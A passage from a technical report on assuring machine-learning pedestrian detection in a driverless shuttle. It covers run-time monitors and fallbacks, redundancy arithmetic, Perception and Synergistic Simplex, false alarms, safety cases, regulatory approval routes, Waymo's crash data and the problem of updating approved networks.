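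F3269 adds an input manager to the monitor, switch and fallback, because these trusted parts must not use unverified data directly. The input manager checks, for example, whether separately measured quantities agree with a known model of behaviour. On the shuttle, it could compare the speed from the wheel sensors with how fast lamp posts approach in data from LiDAR, which measures distance with laser beams. Designers also set an inner limit that triggers the fallback when crossed, and an outer limit beyond which the run-time assurance has failed.

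According to Nagarajan and colleagues, who describe the revision of F3269, the monitor and fallback need the assurance level that the complex function would have needed. If that is level A, the developers must build the monitor, switch and fallback to level A. Every operating condition also needs a monitor that can detect the problem and a fallback that can deal with it. On an icy street, the monitor might work perfectly but the brakes might not stop the shuttle in time. The developers would then have to add a fallback that works on ice or keep the shuttle off icy streets.

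ASTM allows a person to act as the fallback. The shuttle can't use this option, because its argument must not rely on anyone to prevent a collision.

ISO 26262 offers road vehicle engineers a related method called decomposition. They may split a safety requirement between two sufficiently independent elements and develop one or both to a lower level. For ASIL D, the permitted splits are:

| One element | Other element | Possible use on the shuttle |
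| --- | --- | --- |
| ASIL D | Ordinary quality management, with no ASIL | A conventional LiDAR emergency stop at D, and the network with no ASIL |
| ASIL C | ASIL A | The LiDAR stop at C, and the network at A |
| ASIL B | ASIL B | Two different perception channels, each at B |

The split in the first row is the Simplex pattern. In every case, each element must meet the requirement by itself, and the engineers still integrate and test the whole to ASIL D. Two copies of the same network don't qualify, because they contain the same systematic faults.

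Requiring each element to suffice on its own limits what the shuttle can gain. A LiDAR stop can take over the requirement to stop for solid objects in the path, but the network must still recognise people at the roadside, and that requirement stays at ASIL D.

### What a monitor can check

Output monitors compare a proposed action with a safe envelope. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) describes one for groups of simulated aircraft. The untrusted controller was adapted from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system that researchers have mostly analysed with two aircraft. Each aircraft ran the controller against every other aircraft and followed the turn advice for the closest one. In a case with three aircraft, the controller produced unsafe commands, but the monitor kept the group safe. In another case, 15 aircraft came through safely.

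The best evidence from service comes from a system that monitors a human controller, the pilot of an F-16 fighter. When the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft went into a dive. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues give the system's reliability as 98 per cent. If this means that it fails in two emergencies out of a hundred, it reduces the risk by a factor of 50, which would be SIL 1.

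Input monitors check whether the component is operating in the conditions it was designed for. An ODD monitor compares measurements with the limits in the ODD. *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018) proposes checking limits on an unmanned aircraft's altitude, speed and location, and starting a contingency procedure when the aircraft exceeds one. The shuttle could do the same with its rain and light sensors. Such a monitor is simple enough to verify, but it detects only listed conditions, so it would let the shuttle drive into low sun.

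Novelty monitors try to fill this gap by measuring how much an input differs from the training data. They may compare the network's internal activity with its activity on training images, or run several networks and check whether they disagree. But the network can miss the child in a dark coat even when the image as a whole looks normal, because the street, the light and the parked cars are all familiar. A monitor can also flag an image of a carnival float as very unusual when the network has detected everyone around it.

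Tests of input monitors show a trade-off. The data-derived ODD that Christensen, Köster and colleagues tested on collision avoidance let few invalid conditions through but rejected many valid ones. That test used a few physical quantities and a known correct answer, and neither is available for camera images. Christensen and colleagues' paper on safety nets cites a review of certification methods, which found that no single method was sufficient at all levels and that run-time monitoring met only some of the objectives.

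A diverse second channel does the same job as the network in a different way, for example with other sensors or another algorithm. The shuttle brakes if either channel detects a pedestrian. Neither channel has to check whether the other is right, but the safety claim depends on how often both fail at once.

### The arithmetic of redundancy

Suppose each of two channels misses the pedestrian in 1 of every 10,000 encounters. If they fail independently, both miss in 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸ of encounters, which is the shuttle's target. Supporting each channel's figure takes 30,000 failure-free encounters, which a fleet of 100 shuttles could complete in three days.

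Now suppose that a fraction β of each channel's misses has a cause that defeats both, such as spray from a passing lorry. If p is the miss rate of each channel, the joint miss rate is:

β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

| Share of misses with a common cause | Joint miss rate | Multiple of the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 in 100 million | 1 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 9 million | 11 |
| 1% | 1 in a million | 101 |
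| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 1,001 |

Engineers commonly assume a common-cause share of 1 to 10 per cent for redundant hardware, so 1 per cent is optimistic. Even if each channel missed only 1 encounter in 20,000, the common-cause share would still have to stay below about 0.015 per cent.

Channels can fail together even if they share no parts. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 is hard, and each channel misses a tenth of the hard encounters and none of the others. Each channel then misses 1 encounter in 10,000 overall. Even if their errors on hard encounters are independent, both channels miss 1 hard encounter in 100, or 1 encounter in 100,000 overall. Multiplying their overall miss rates would give 1 in 100 million, which is a thousand times too low. Using different sensors reduces the problem, because darkness affects a camera but not LiDAR, although fog affects both.

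The developers could try to demonstrate by testing that the channels are independent enough. They would have to show that the second channel misses at most 1 in 10,000 of the pedestrians whom the first one misses. By the testing formula, they need 30,000 such cases, with the second channel detecting the pedestrian in all of them. As the first channel misses only 1 encounter in 10,000, collecting these cases takes:

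30,000 × 10,000 = 3 × 10⁸ encounters

This is the original test, which takes 82 years. The test is just as long however the target is divided. If the first channel misses a fraction p of encounters and the second must miss at most a fraction q of those, the test takes 3/(p × q) encounters, the same number needed to show that a single channel has a miss rate of at most p × q.

To support the modest claim that the second channel catches 99 per cent of the first one's misses, the developers need 300 misses, which the fleet could collect in 300 days. This would support a joint miss rate of about one in a million. The remaining factor of 100 has to come from an engineering argument, such as that the two sensors rely on different physics, which is hard to quantify.

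### The objection for perception

Run-time assurance works well for control because the monitor knows what safe means. Whether an aircraft will hit the ground follows from its position, its speed and a map. For perception, the monitor would have to know whether a pedestrian is in front of the shuttle. If conventional software could tell, the developers would use that software and leave out the network. If it can't, the monitor can't catch the network's mistakes. (The safety nets for ACAS Xu escape this objection, because a table supplies the right answers.)

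The most developed reply is that the monitor can have an easier task than the component. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that a vehicle can avoid collisions if it detects which areas are occupied, without identifying what occupies them. The monitor also doesn't need an accurate outline of an obstacle. It can safely underestimate the distance to an obstacle, but any overestimate must stay within a strict limit.

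The monitor uses LiDAR and Depth Clustering, an algorithm that involves no ML. The algorithm compares the points hit by neighbouring beams, one above the other. The line between two such points is nearly level on a flat road but steep on the back of a car. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, the algorithm marks an obstacle. Bansal and colleagues used the beam angles to calculate how tall an object must be at each distance for the algorithm to mark it. For the sensor on Waymo's robotaxis, this height was under half a metre throughout the sensor's 75-metre range. The monitor brakes when it finds an obstacle that the network has missed and that could lead to a collision.

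They tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public data, which contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 as detected. The researchers examined the other 163 by hand and concluded that 153 had inaccurate labels and that the algorithm had found the remaining 10 but split each in two, which left no misses. Many of these obstacles were the same vehicles in successive scans, and even 7,565 independent successes would only show that the miss rate is below about one in 2,500. The case for the monitor therefore depends on the geometry, and the data serve as a check.

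In simulation, the network was made to overlook a stationary vehicle. With a deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared, the speed formula gave a limit of 17.7 metres per second (64 kilometres an hour). Below that speed, a car with the monitor did as well as one that braked from the start of the run, but above it, the car with the monitor had more collisions.

The guarantee has gaps that matter for the shuttle:

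- It covers obstacles that stand still or move away. A pedestrian who walks into the shuttle's path is neither.
- LiDAR loses range in bad air. Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts it to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. A range of 75 metres would shrink to 7.5 in haze, slightly less than the shuttle needs to stop.
- The lowest beam of Waymo's roof sensor reaches the ground 6.7 metres away. The test left out closer obstacles, for which a vehicle needs additional sensors.
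- The geometric analysis covers how the algorithm separates obstacles from the road, but not the later steps that group points and remove false detections.

Even so, the reply refutes the general objection. A monitor that ignores categories could not have made the same error as Uber's software, which discarded Elaine Herzberg's tracking history each time it reclassified her. However, the guarantee would not have covered Herzberg, because she was walking across the road.

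Another reply is that a sufficiently cautious fallback lets the monitor work with very little information. At 5 kilometres an hour, the shuttle stops in about a metre and in less than a second, during which an adult walks about 1.4 metres. It could then stop for any object within 1.4 metres of its path, instead of having to recognise people within 3.5 metres. This would be tolerable for a short stretch in bad light, but not for normal trips across a town.

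If these measures reliably prevented nine in ten of the collisions that the network's misses would otherwise cause, the network could miss one encounter in ten million instead of one in a hundred million. The test would then take about eight years instead of 82. The remaining tenth of collisions would involve people who step out from the roadside, and the original objection still applies to those cases.

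### Synergistic Simplex

A cautious monitor often stops a vehicle unnecessarily because it has little information about what it detects. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce these stops by letting the monitor and the ML system exchange information.

Safety engineers normally forbid a trusted monitor to use ML outputs. Synergistic Simplex allows this if the output comes from a function that neither feeds the monitored function nor depends on it. For example, the monitor may use the ML system's lane detection to decide how to respond to an obstacle that the obstacle detector missed. It brakes for obstacles in the vehicle's own lane, releases the throttle for those in adjacent lanes and ignores the rest. It must not use a function that feeds the obstacle detector, such as image preprocessing, because one fault there could cause errors in both the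 detector and the monitor.

When the monitor finds an obstacle that the ML system has missed, it sends the obstacle's location to the planning software, which may propose a new route. If the monitor can verify that the route is safe, the vehicle follows it. Otherwise, the vehicle brakes.

The researchers tested the use of lane detection in the driving simulator CARLA, with ten runs for each design and a stationary obstacle that the ML system overlooked:

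| Design | Obstacle in the same lane: collisions | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ML system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

No design hit the obstacle when it was in the next lane. When it was in the same lane, the two designs with monitors completed no routes, because each run ended once the vehicle had stopped. The researchers tested replanning separately in another simulator, nuPlan, where the vehicle found a way past in 29 of 39 runs. They never tested stopping and replanning together in one system, because the driving software in the first simulator, CARLA, couldn't accept instructions from the monitor.

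These results show that, in simple cases, a monitor can interfere less without causing collisions. The tests used clear daylight, no traffic and only stationary obstacles, and ten runs are too few to assess rare failures. The design also assumes that lane detection is correct. The researchers defend this assumption by comparing lane detection with brakes, which every vehicle needs anyway. But unlike brakes, a lane detection network has no known failure rate and no established way of demonstrating one.

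The proof also relies on a different kind of independence from the redundancy calculation. It requires that no data pass between lane detection and obstacle detection, but the two may still use the same camera, and in CARLA both came from one large network. Low sun could therefore make the network misplace the lane and miss a pedestrian at the same moment. The paper includes a formula for such double failures. If the lane error alone would cause an accident in 20 per cent of cases, the missed obstacle alone would do so in 90 per cent, and the lane error misleads the monitor in half, the chance of an accident is 92 per cent with no monitor, 56 per cent with Synergistic Simplex and 20 per cent with Perception Simplex. Synergistic Simplex gives less protection than Perception Simplex in the worst case so that the vehicle can be more useful.

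This trade-off would be worse for the shuttle than for a car on a motorway. A pedestrian on the pavement is outside the shuttle's lane, and if the monitor only releases the throttle in response, the pedestrian's safety still depends on the network.

### The cost of false alarms

The shuttle's requirements allow one false stop in 50 hours. A LiDAR that scans the street ten times a second makes 1.8 million scans in that time, so if a single scan can trigger the brakes, almost none of them can contain a false obstacle. The developers can instead require three scans in a row to show an obstacle before the shuttle brakes. This delays braking by a fifth of a second and lengthens the stopping distance from 8 metres to 9.

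False stops are a bigger problem with novelty monitors because real failures are so rare. Suppose the network misses 1 encounter in 10,000, and the monitor catches nine in ten of these misses but also reacts to 1 per cent of ordinary encounters. In 100,000 encounters, it would prevent 9 misses and stop the shuttle unnecessarily about 1,000 times. That is one false stop every ten hours, five times the allowed rate.

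False stops can injure passengers or cause a following car to run into the shuttle. They can also lead people to weaken the protection. Uber delayed its emergency response by a second because of false alarms, and an F-16 pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch Auto GCAS off. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the designers of Auto GCAS therefore ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering.

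In 1995, researchers had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they felt they had to, in order to find out when pilots would regard an intervention as a nuisance. From the results, the designers decided that Auto GCAS should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained before it would be too late to pull up. They also blocked it from acting when a system it relies on has failed, because faulty navigation data might cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

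### When stopping is not safe

The shuttle's fallback is simple because a stationary shuttle is usually safe. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so its fallback has to lead to a pattern of movement that it can safely repeat. Hobbs and colleagues give the examples of an aircraft circling in clear airspace and a spacecraft in an orbit that keeps it away from another spacecraft. The monitor must check that both the pattern and the whole path to it are safe.

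An aircraft can circle only until its fuel runs out, so if it depends on a network to find the runway, it eventually needs another way to land, such as radio guidance from the airport. Engineers call a fallback fail-functional if it continues the task at reduced performance instead of ending it. Such a fallback is much harder to build than an emergency brake, and it may have to do most of what the network did. The perception objection then applies in full, unless the fallback can use information that the network doesn't need, such as the radio signal.

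Even the shuttle has places where it shouldn't stop, such as a railway level crossing. Its developers could prevent it from entering the crossing until its LiDAR detects enough free space on the far side. If someone steps in front of it while it is on the tracks, it still has to brake, and it then needs a verified way to back out or warn the railway before a train arrives.

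## Approval, evidence from service and later changes

The shuttle's developers now have a network, a LiDAR channel that looks for people the network misses, and records of how they built and tested both. They still have to turn these into a safety argument that an outsider can judge. In aviation, and in countries that approve vehicles before sale, a public authority then accepts or rejects the argument, but no US federal authority does this for cars.

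### The shuttle's safety case

Engineers usually present the argument as a safety case, the format of claims, evidence and reasoning that AMLAS also follows. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for autonomous systems with ML components. The templates start from a claim such as "the system is adequately safe", which is too vague for any evidence to support directly, and divide it into narrower claims until a test or an analysis can support or refute each one. Every division needs a side claim to justify it. For example, if the developers argue separately for day and night, the side claim is that the two cover all conditions, and an assessor might question whether either includes dusk.

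The templates also record defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a video in which the LiDAR channel misses someone in a black raincoat. An undercutting defeater only weakens the support for the claim. For example, if half the test encounters took place on one street, the network may still be good, but the test is weaker evidence of that than the same number of encounters spread across many streets would be.

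Suppose people drove 100 shuttles for 300 days while the equipment ran in the background. The shuttles had 3 million encounters, and the network missed 300 of them. A much-shortened safety case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Open doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The shuttle stops in time if it receives a report at 8 metres | Brake tests on wet and dry roads | A running child can come from outside the strip the network watches |
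| The network misses about 1 encounter in 10,000 | 300 misses in 3 million encounters | The test routes passed only two schools |
| The LiDAR channel detects the people the network misses | It detected all 300 | Fog affects both channels, and few of the 300 stepped off a kerb |
| The shuttle stays within its ODD | Tests of the rain and light sensors | No sensor measures glare |
| The tested version is the one in service | Configuration records and tests on the shuttle's computer | A supplier might change the camera's software |

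The second and third rows together support a limit of about one dangerous miss in a million encounters. The target is 100 times lower, and no measurement covers that gap, which should be stated in the safety case.

Safety cases don't always disclose such gaps. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's safety case had been largely a paperwork exercise. The people who prepared and checked it assumed that a type with 30 years of service must be safe. They didn't try to prove that claim wrong, and they left about 40 per cent of the hazards open.

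An independent assessor should do exactly that. For the shuttle, these challenges would probably come first:

- How did the developers find the 300 misses? If the LiDAR channel revealed them, it detected all 300 by definition, and the evidence in the third row is circular. The developers need another way to discover that somebody was there.
- Does any step depend on a person? A claim that a dirty lens is harmless may quietly assume that a remote operator notices it.
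- Do the routes in the test resemble the routes in service, especially near schools?
- Which results did the developers leave out, such as abandoned networks or tests they repeated after a failure?
- Has anyone outside the team tried to add hazards to the list?

The first challenge is the most damaging. People could check a random sample of the footage, but if both channels miss one encounter in a million, a sample of 30,000 encounters will almost certainly contain none that both missed.

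UL 4600, which the US standards organisation UL first published in 2020, is a standard for safety cases of this kind and covers autonomous products that have to work without human intervention. Developers must address long lists of hazards and pitfalls or explain why an item doesn't apply, and an independent assessor checks the result. Bloomfield and colleagues cite it as an example of a move towards standards that set objectives without prescribing exactly how to meet them. So UL 4600 doesn't set a maximum acceptable risk. A team could conform by claiming one miss in a million encounters, provided it could defend that risk as acceptable.

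More recent work concerns AI systems that are harder to describe than a pedestrian detector. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, argue that safety cases from aviation and nuclear engineering assume precise specifications and known failure modes. Developers of generative AI often discover what a model can do only after training it, and they may have no correct answer to compare its output with. The shuttle's output can be compared with a correct answer, since a pedestrian was either there or not. Lee and colleagues also describe arguments that a system is no worse than whatever it replaces, even though nobody formally certified the predecessor. The new international rules for driverless vehicles define safety this way, with a human driver as the baseline.

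### Three routes to approval

The same safety case would meet different treatment depending on who had to accept it:

| | Aviation type certification | UN regulation on automated driving | US self-certification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides before service | The aviation authority | The vehicle approval authority | The manufacturer |
| Required safety | Failure rates and assurance levels that depend on severity | At least that of a competent and careful human driver | Existing vehicle standards, none of them specific to automated driving |
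| What the authority sees beforehand | Evidence of compliance with each applicable rule | An audited safety management system, a safety case and test results | No safety case |
| Control after release | Approval of major design changes; mandatory corrections | Monitoring and reporting by the manufacturer | Crash reports, investigations and recalls |

In aviation, the applicant and the authority first agree which rules apply and how the applicant will show compliance with each. The applicant then produces the evidence, and the authority reviews it and issues a type certificate for the design. According to EASA's AI Roadmap 2.0, certification projects for systems that support pilots and air traffic controllers already apply EASA's first two AI concept papers through special conditions. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA said that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations".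 An authority that took this literally would reject a shuttle whose evidence fell short of its target by a factor of 100.

The UN regulation has no such number. The UN's vehicle forum, WP.29, approved the draft, designated Regulation No. 185, on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), but the vote didn't make it law. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties to the underlying 1958 agreement six months to object. If no more than a fifth of them do, the regulation would be adopted and enter into force on the same day, at the end of January 2027.

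WP.29 approved a parallel text, a global technical regulation (GTR), under a separate 1998 agreement whose members include the US and China. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), countries that apply Regulation 185 are bound by it and recognise one another's approvals, while the GTR is a template that each country may choose to write into its own law.

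Both texts cover systems that do all the driving within a defined ODD. This includes cars that hand back control to a driver on request as well as vehicles without a driver, such as the shuttle. The manufacturer has to provide:

- a safety management system covering development, production and operation, which the authority audits
- a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence
- results from simulation, test tracks and real roads, with evidence that the test methods are credible
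- a system for monitoring vehicles in service and reporting significant safety events

According to a report of WP.29's March session in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), the drafts rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. This suits a component without a complete specification but leaves a lot to the approval authority's judgement.

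Draft guidance described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the "competent and careful human driver" as a general concept. Manufacturers explain how they apply it, and the guidance doesn't presume that any one approach is better. Two manufacturers could therefore compare their systems with quite different baselines.

At an average speed of 15 kilometres an hour, the shuttle's target of 10⁻⁷ dangerous misses an hour is about 1.1 per 100 million miles. US crashes killed 1.09 people over the same distance in the figures Kalra and Paddock used. Most pedestrians survive being hit at 20 kilometres an hour or less, so a shuttle that met its target would probably kill far fewer people per mile. But the US average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so it is a lower standard than a competent and careful driver. The evidence in the safety case supports only an upper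 limit of 107 dangerous misses per 100 million miles. Injuries on US roads are about 70 times as common as deaths, which gives roughly 76 injuries over that distance. On these rough figures, the developers couldn't quite show that the shuttle injures people no more often than average drivers do, let alone careful ones.

Governments are working on gaps in the UN rules. GlobalAutoRegs summarises papers for an October 2026 meeting, including one in which the UK lists requirements that have no matching assessment provision. In another, the UK considers how a vehicle should perform when the remote support it expects doesn't arrive. The shuttle's argument already covers that case for collisions, because it doesn't depend on human help.

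Japan raised a problem with end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to decisions. The problem affects the structure of the safety case. The shuttle's developers can make separate claims about detection and braking because different software does each job. An end-to-end model may not produce an identifiable report of a pedestrian that can be tested, and after a crash, investigators may not be able to tell whether the model missed a person or made a bad decision. Japan proposed identifying such issues before deciding whether to amend the rules.

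The EU has had its own approval procedure since 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets technical specifications for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles, and approval authorities or their technical services assess each system against them. A manufacturer in the EU can therefore seek approval for a driverless shuttle without waiting for Regulation 185.

US law requires manufacturers to certify that their vehicles meet federal motor vehicle safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets these standards and can investigate defects and order recalls, but it doesn't approve models before sale. Inside Global Tech noted in May 2026 that no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force. A shuttle with ordinary controls that met the existing standards for brakes, lights and so on could be legal under federal law without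 any federal regulator having seen its safety case. Some states add their own checks, such as California, which requires permits for driverless operation.

NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and may include chapters on safety cases and driverless deployment. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the agency is taking comments on the topics until 31 July 2027.

Under self-certification, most official scrutiny comes after the harm. In October 2023, a car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise in San Francisco. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles. The authorities acted quickly once they knew what had happened, but vehicles with the fault were already on public roads. An approval authority might also have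 missed the fault, because someone would have had to think of testing whether the vehicle could detect a person underneath it.

### Does waiting for proof cost lives?

Requiring proof before release also leads to deaths if the new system would have been safer than the drivers it replaces. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves made this case in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a study for the research organisation RAND. They modelled US road deaths under many assumptions about how quickly automated vehicles would spread and improve. They compared releasing the vehicles when they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. Over the long run, early release led to fewer deaths or about the same number under all the assumptions they examined, and in some cases waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

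In this model, early release begins saving lives sooner and lets developers learn from experience on the road, so the vehicles improve faster. The faster improvement is less certain because it depends on developers finding faults and fixing them without introducing new ones.

The model also assumes a level of safety at release that a regulator would have to measure. At the US death rate, a fleet would need to drive about 25 billion miles to have even a 50 per cent chance of showing, at 95 per cent confidence, that it was 10 per cent safer. Human drivers would cause about 271 deaths over that distance. The safer fleet would cause about 27 fewer, which is only just enough to distinguish from the random variation of about 16 in such a count. Nobody can collect that evidence before release. Kalra and Groves have a good argument against demanding near perfection from vehicles known to be somewhat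 safer than people, but a regulator can't use it to identify those vehicles.

People who favour waiting object that some of the risk falls on people who didn't choose it. Passengers chose to ride the shuttle and its owners profit from it, but a pedestrian crossing the road did neither, much as Elaine Herzberg had no part in Uber's test. Average deaths could also fall while a particular group, such as wheelchair users, faced more danger than before. And a fault would be present in every vehicle at once, unlike one person's bad driving. These objections are reasons to want more than a fall in average deaths, though they don't establish that waiting is right, since people hit by human drivers didn't consent either.

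The urgency of deploying a system depends largely on what it replaces. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, so a modest improvement to cars could save thousands. A shuttle that replaces a slow bus with a professional driver could save very few people, so its developers can't claim the same urgency. Airliners are already so safe that a new system could prevent few deaths but might cause many, which helps explain why aviation authorities are willing to wait.

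### What the Waymo fleet shows

The best evidence for early release comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Kusano and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with human benchmarks for the same areas. Waymo drove these miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. Its vehicles had 85 per cent fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or worse, 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections.

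These differences are too large to dismiss as chance, but the uncertainty is considerable. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction in serious crashes runs from 39 to 99 per cent. Waymo's researchers carried out the study, although the journal had other experts review it. The researchers had to estimate how many minor crashes by human drivers go unreported, because Waymo has to report even small ones. That adjustment matters less for serious injuries, which the police usually record.

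A distance of 56.7 million miles is too short to show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the national rate, human drivers would be expected to cause about 0.6 deaths over that distance. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a 54 per cent chance of causing none, so a record of no deaths would be weak evidence that the fleet is safer. Waymo has since published figures for longer distances on its website, and the evidence on deaths will improve as the distance grows. We can reasonably expect a system that avoids serious injuries to avoid deaths too only if the same kinds of crash cause both. A rare failure at high speed could kill people without changing the injury count much.

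Waymo also updated its software during those miles, so the study describes a series of systems and the company that maintained them. That may be the most useful thing to measure for passengers deciding whether to take a taxi, but it is less direct evidence for an assessor who has to approve one version.

Waymo's record shows that a vehicle dependent on ML can be safer than human drivers in ordinary city traffic. It doesn't show that another vehicle, such as the shuttle, comes close to that level, because the shuttle's network has different sensors and training data. Waymo obtained this evidence by operating on public roads, so the study couldn't have been part of the case for deploying the first driverless taxi.

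### Gathering evidence without full release

In a staged release, developers begin with a few vehicles on easy routes at low speed, and expand only if the results are good. This limits how many people a hidden fault can hurt, but it doesn't make the evidence accumulate faster. After 3 million encounters without a joint miss, an observer with no other information would, by Littlewood and Strigini's formula, give the shuttle a 50 per cent chance of getting through another 3 million and a 1 per cent chance of reaching the required 300 million. An assessor who agrees to a staged release should therefore decide in advance what happens after a dangerous miss, because by this estimate one is likely.

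Developers can learn more from each stage by counting near misses, which are far more common than injuries. GlobalAutoRegs summarises European Commission research on such indicators, based on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, meaning that it would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88 per cent of the time. An indicator like this can reveal that a fleet is following other vehicles too closely. Such indicators work less well for undetected pedestrians, because the shuttle's log contains no near miss with someone its sensors never detected.

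Developers can also gain experience by running the system in shadow mode before it controls anything. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's latest draft concept paper allows such "shadow operations" as a source of service experience. They suit a detector better than a system that steers, because the decisions of a steering system running in the background don't affect the situations it meets next.

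Shadow operation also doesn't require the developers to own a fleet. If 10,000 city buses carried the shuttle's cameras and each had ten encounters an hour for ten hours a day, they would log a million encounters a day. The failure-free test that takes 100 shuttles 82 years would then take 300 days. This would be expensive, but it is probably the most realistic way to collect enough encounters. The cameras would have to sit at the shuttle's height, and the other conditions for a valid test would still apply. The hardest condition to meet would be finding every miss, because no team of people can watch 300 million encounters.

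Another approach is to give credit for the good a system does. Certification has traditionally considered only what happens when equipment fails. EASA's *Net Safety Benefit* (2021), a policy for small aircraft, lets an applicant develop safety-enhancing equipment to an assurance level one step lower than usual, for example DAL C instead of B. Safety equipment can otherwise cost so much to certify that owners go without it. The policy has firm conditions:

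- The equipment must go into an existing type of single-engine aeroplane or small helicopter within certain certification classes.
- It must address a hazard that EASA has already identified as a priority.
- It must not let the aircraft do anything new, such as flying on instruments when it was previously limited to good visibility.
- An EASA board decides each case and may refuse. It doesn't accept DAL D for failures that could be catastrophic.

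The credit reduces only the required rigour of development. The severity of each failure and its allowed probability stay the same, so the applicant must meet the same numerical target with less evidence from the development process.

According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the draft concept paper would extend the idea to AI. An AI system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could have its required level lowered by one, though not for the most catastrophic failures and not below a set minimum. If aviation rules applied to the shuttle, failure to detect a pedestrian would require DAL B. The credit could lower this to C, the highest level that ED-324 covers, which could open the standard to functions that can kill people. EASA would still have to decide whether applicants may use the credit this way. It already warned in its 2021 policy that combining the credit with other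 relaxed criteria may count the same benefit twice.

The word "demonstrably" also brings back the original problem. The benefit of a warning system that helps a pilot is fairly easy to see, because the pilot still flies the aircraft if the warning fails. A network that replaces a driver has a net benefit only if it is better than the driver overall, and showing that takes as many miles of driving as before.

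### Changing an approved network

An approval applies to one configuration. Retraining affects the whole network, so developers can't assume that any of the old results still hold. Authorities therefore generally expect developers to freeze a network before approval and keep it frozen in service.

A team that uses somebody else's model may not even be able to do that. Lee and colleagues point out that suppliers of large language models can update them in ways the system owner doesn't control. The shuttle's developers avoid this risk if they keep their own copy of the network.

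A frozen network's performance can fall as streets change. A network trained before electric scooters became common may be worse at detecting people who ride them, so its miss rate can rise even though its parameters haven't changed. EASA's conference paper therefore suggests asking applicants how they will detect falling performance and data drift after deployment. A frozen network also keeps its known faults. If the developers learn that it often misses people carrying umbrellas, they may have to choose between leaving the fault in place and replacing a well-tested network with a less tested one.

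The developers can reduce the conflict by running both networks on the 3 million recorded encounters and comparing the results case by case, as they would after converting a network for new hardware. Even if the comparison finds no new misses, it shows only that new misses occur in fewer than about one encounter in a million. The recordings are also weaker evidence if the developers used them for retraining.

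A more conservative option is to keep the old network and add the new one, so that the shuttle brakes if either detects a pedestrian. Provided the computer runs both in time, the shuttle can't miss anyone the old network would have detected, and the old evidence still gives an upper limit on missed pedestrians. However, this requires twice the computing, and the shuttle brakes for the false alarms of both networks.

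According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands has proposed an "AI management system", in which authorities would regulate how the manufacturer handles data, training, testing and updates. Model updates wouldn't need fresh approval, so fixes would reach vehicles sooner. But the proposal rests on the same assumption as learning assurance, that a good process reliably produces a good network, and here no authority would check the individual network.

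US medical regulation offers a more specific arrangement. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves or clears many medical devices before sale, including software that finds signs of disease in scans. A manufacturer may submit a predetermined change control plan with its application, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without another application. The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices, which it finalised in December 2024, gives such a plan three parts:

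- a description of the intended changes, which must be specific enough to verify
- a protocol for making them, covering data, retraining, tests with acceptance criteria, and how the update reaches users
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they affect one another

This advance approval doesn't cover a change that is outside the plan or that fails its tests. The plan also can't be used to give the device a new intended use.

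This works well for medical software because developers can often repeat the decisive test. If a program finds 90 per cent of tumours, about 900 scans with known tumours are enough to measure that rate to within 2 percentage points. A hospital group could collect a fresh set for each update. A protocol that measured the shuttle's miss rate directly would need 300 million new encounters for each update.

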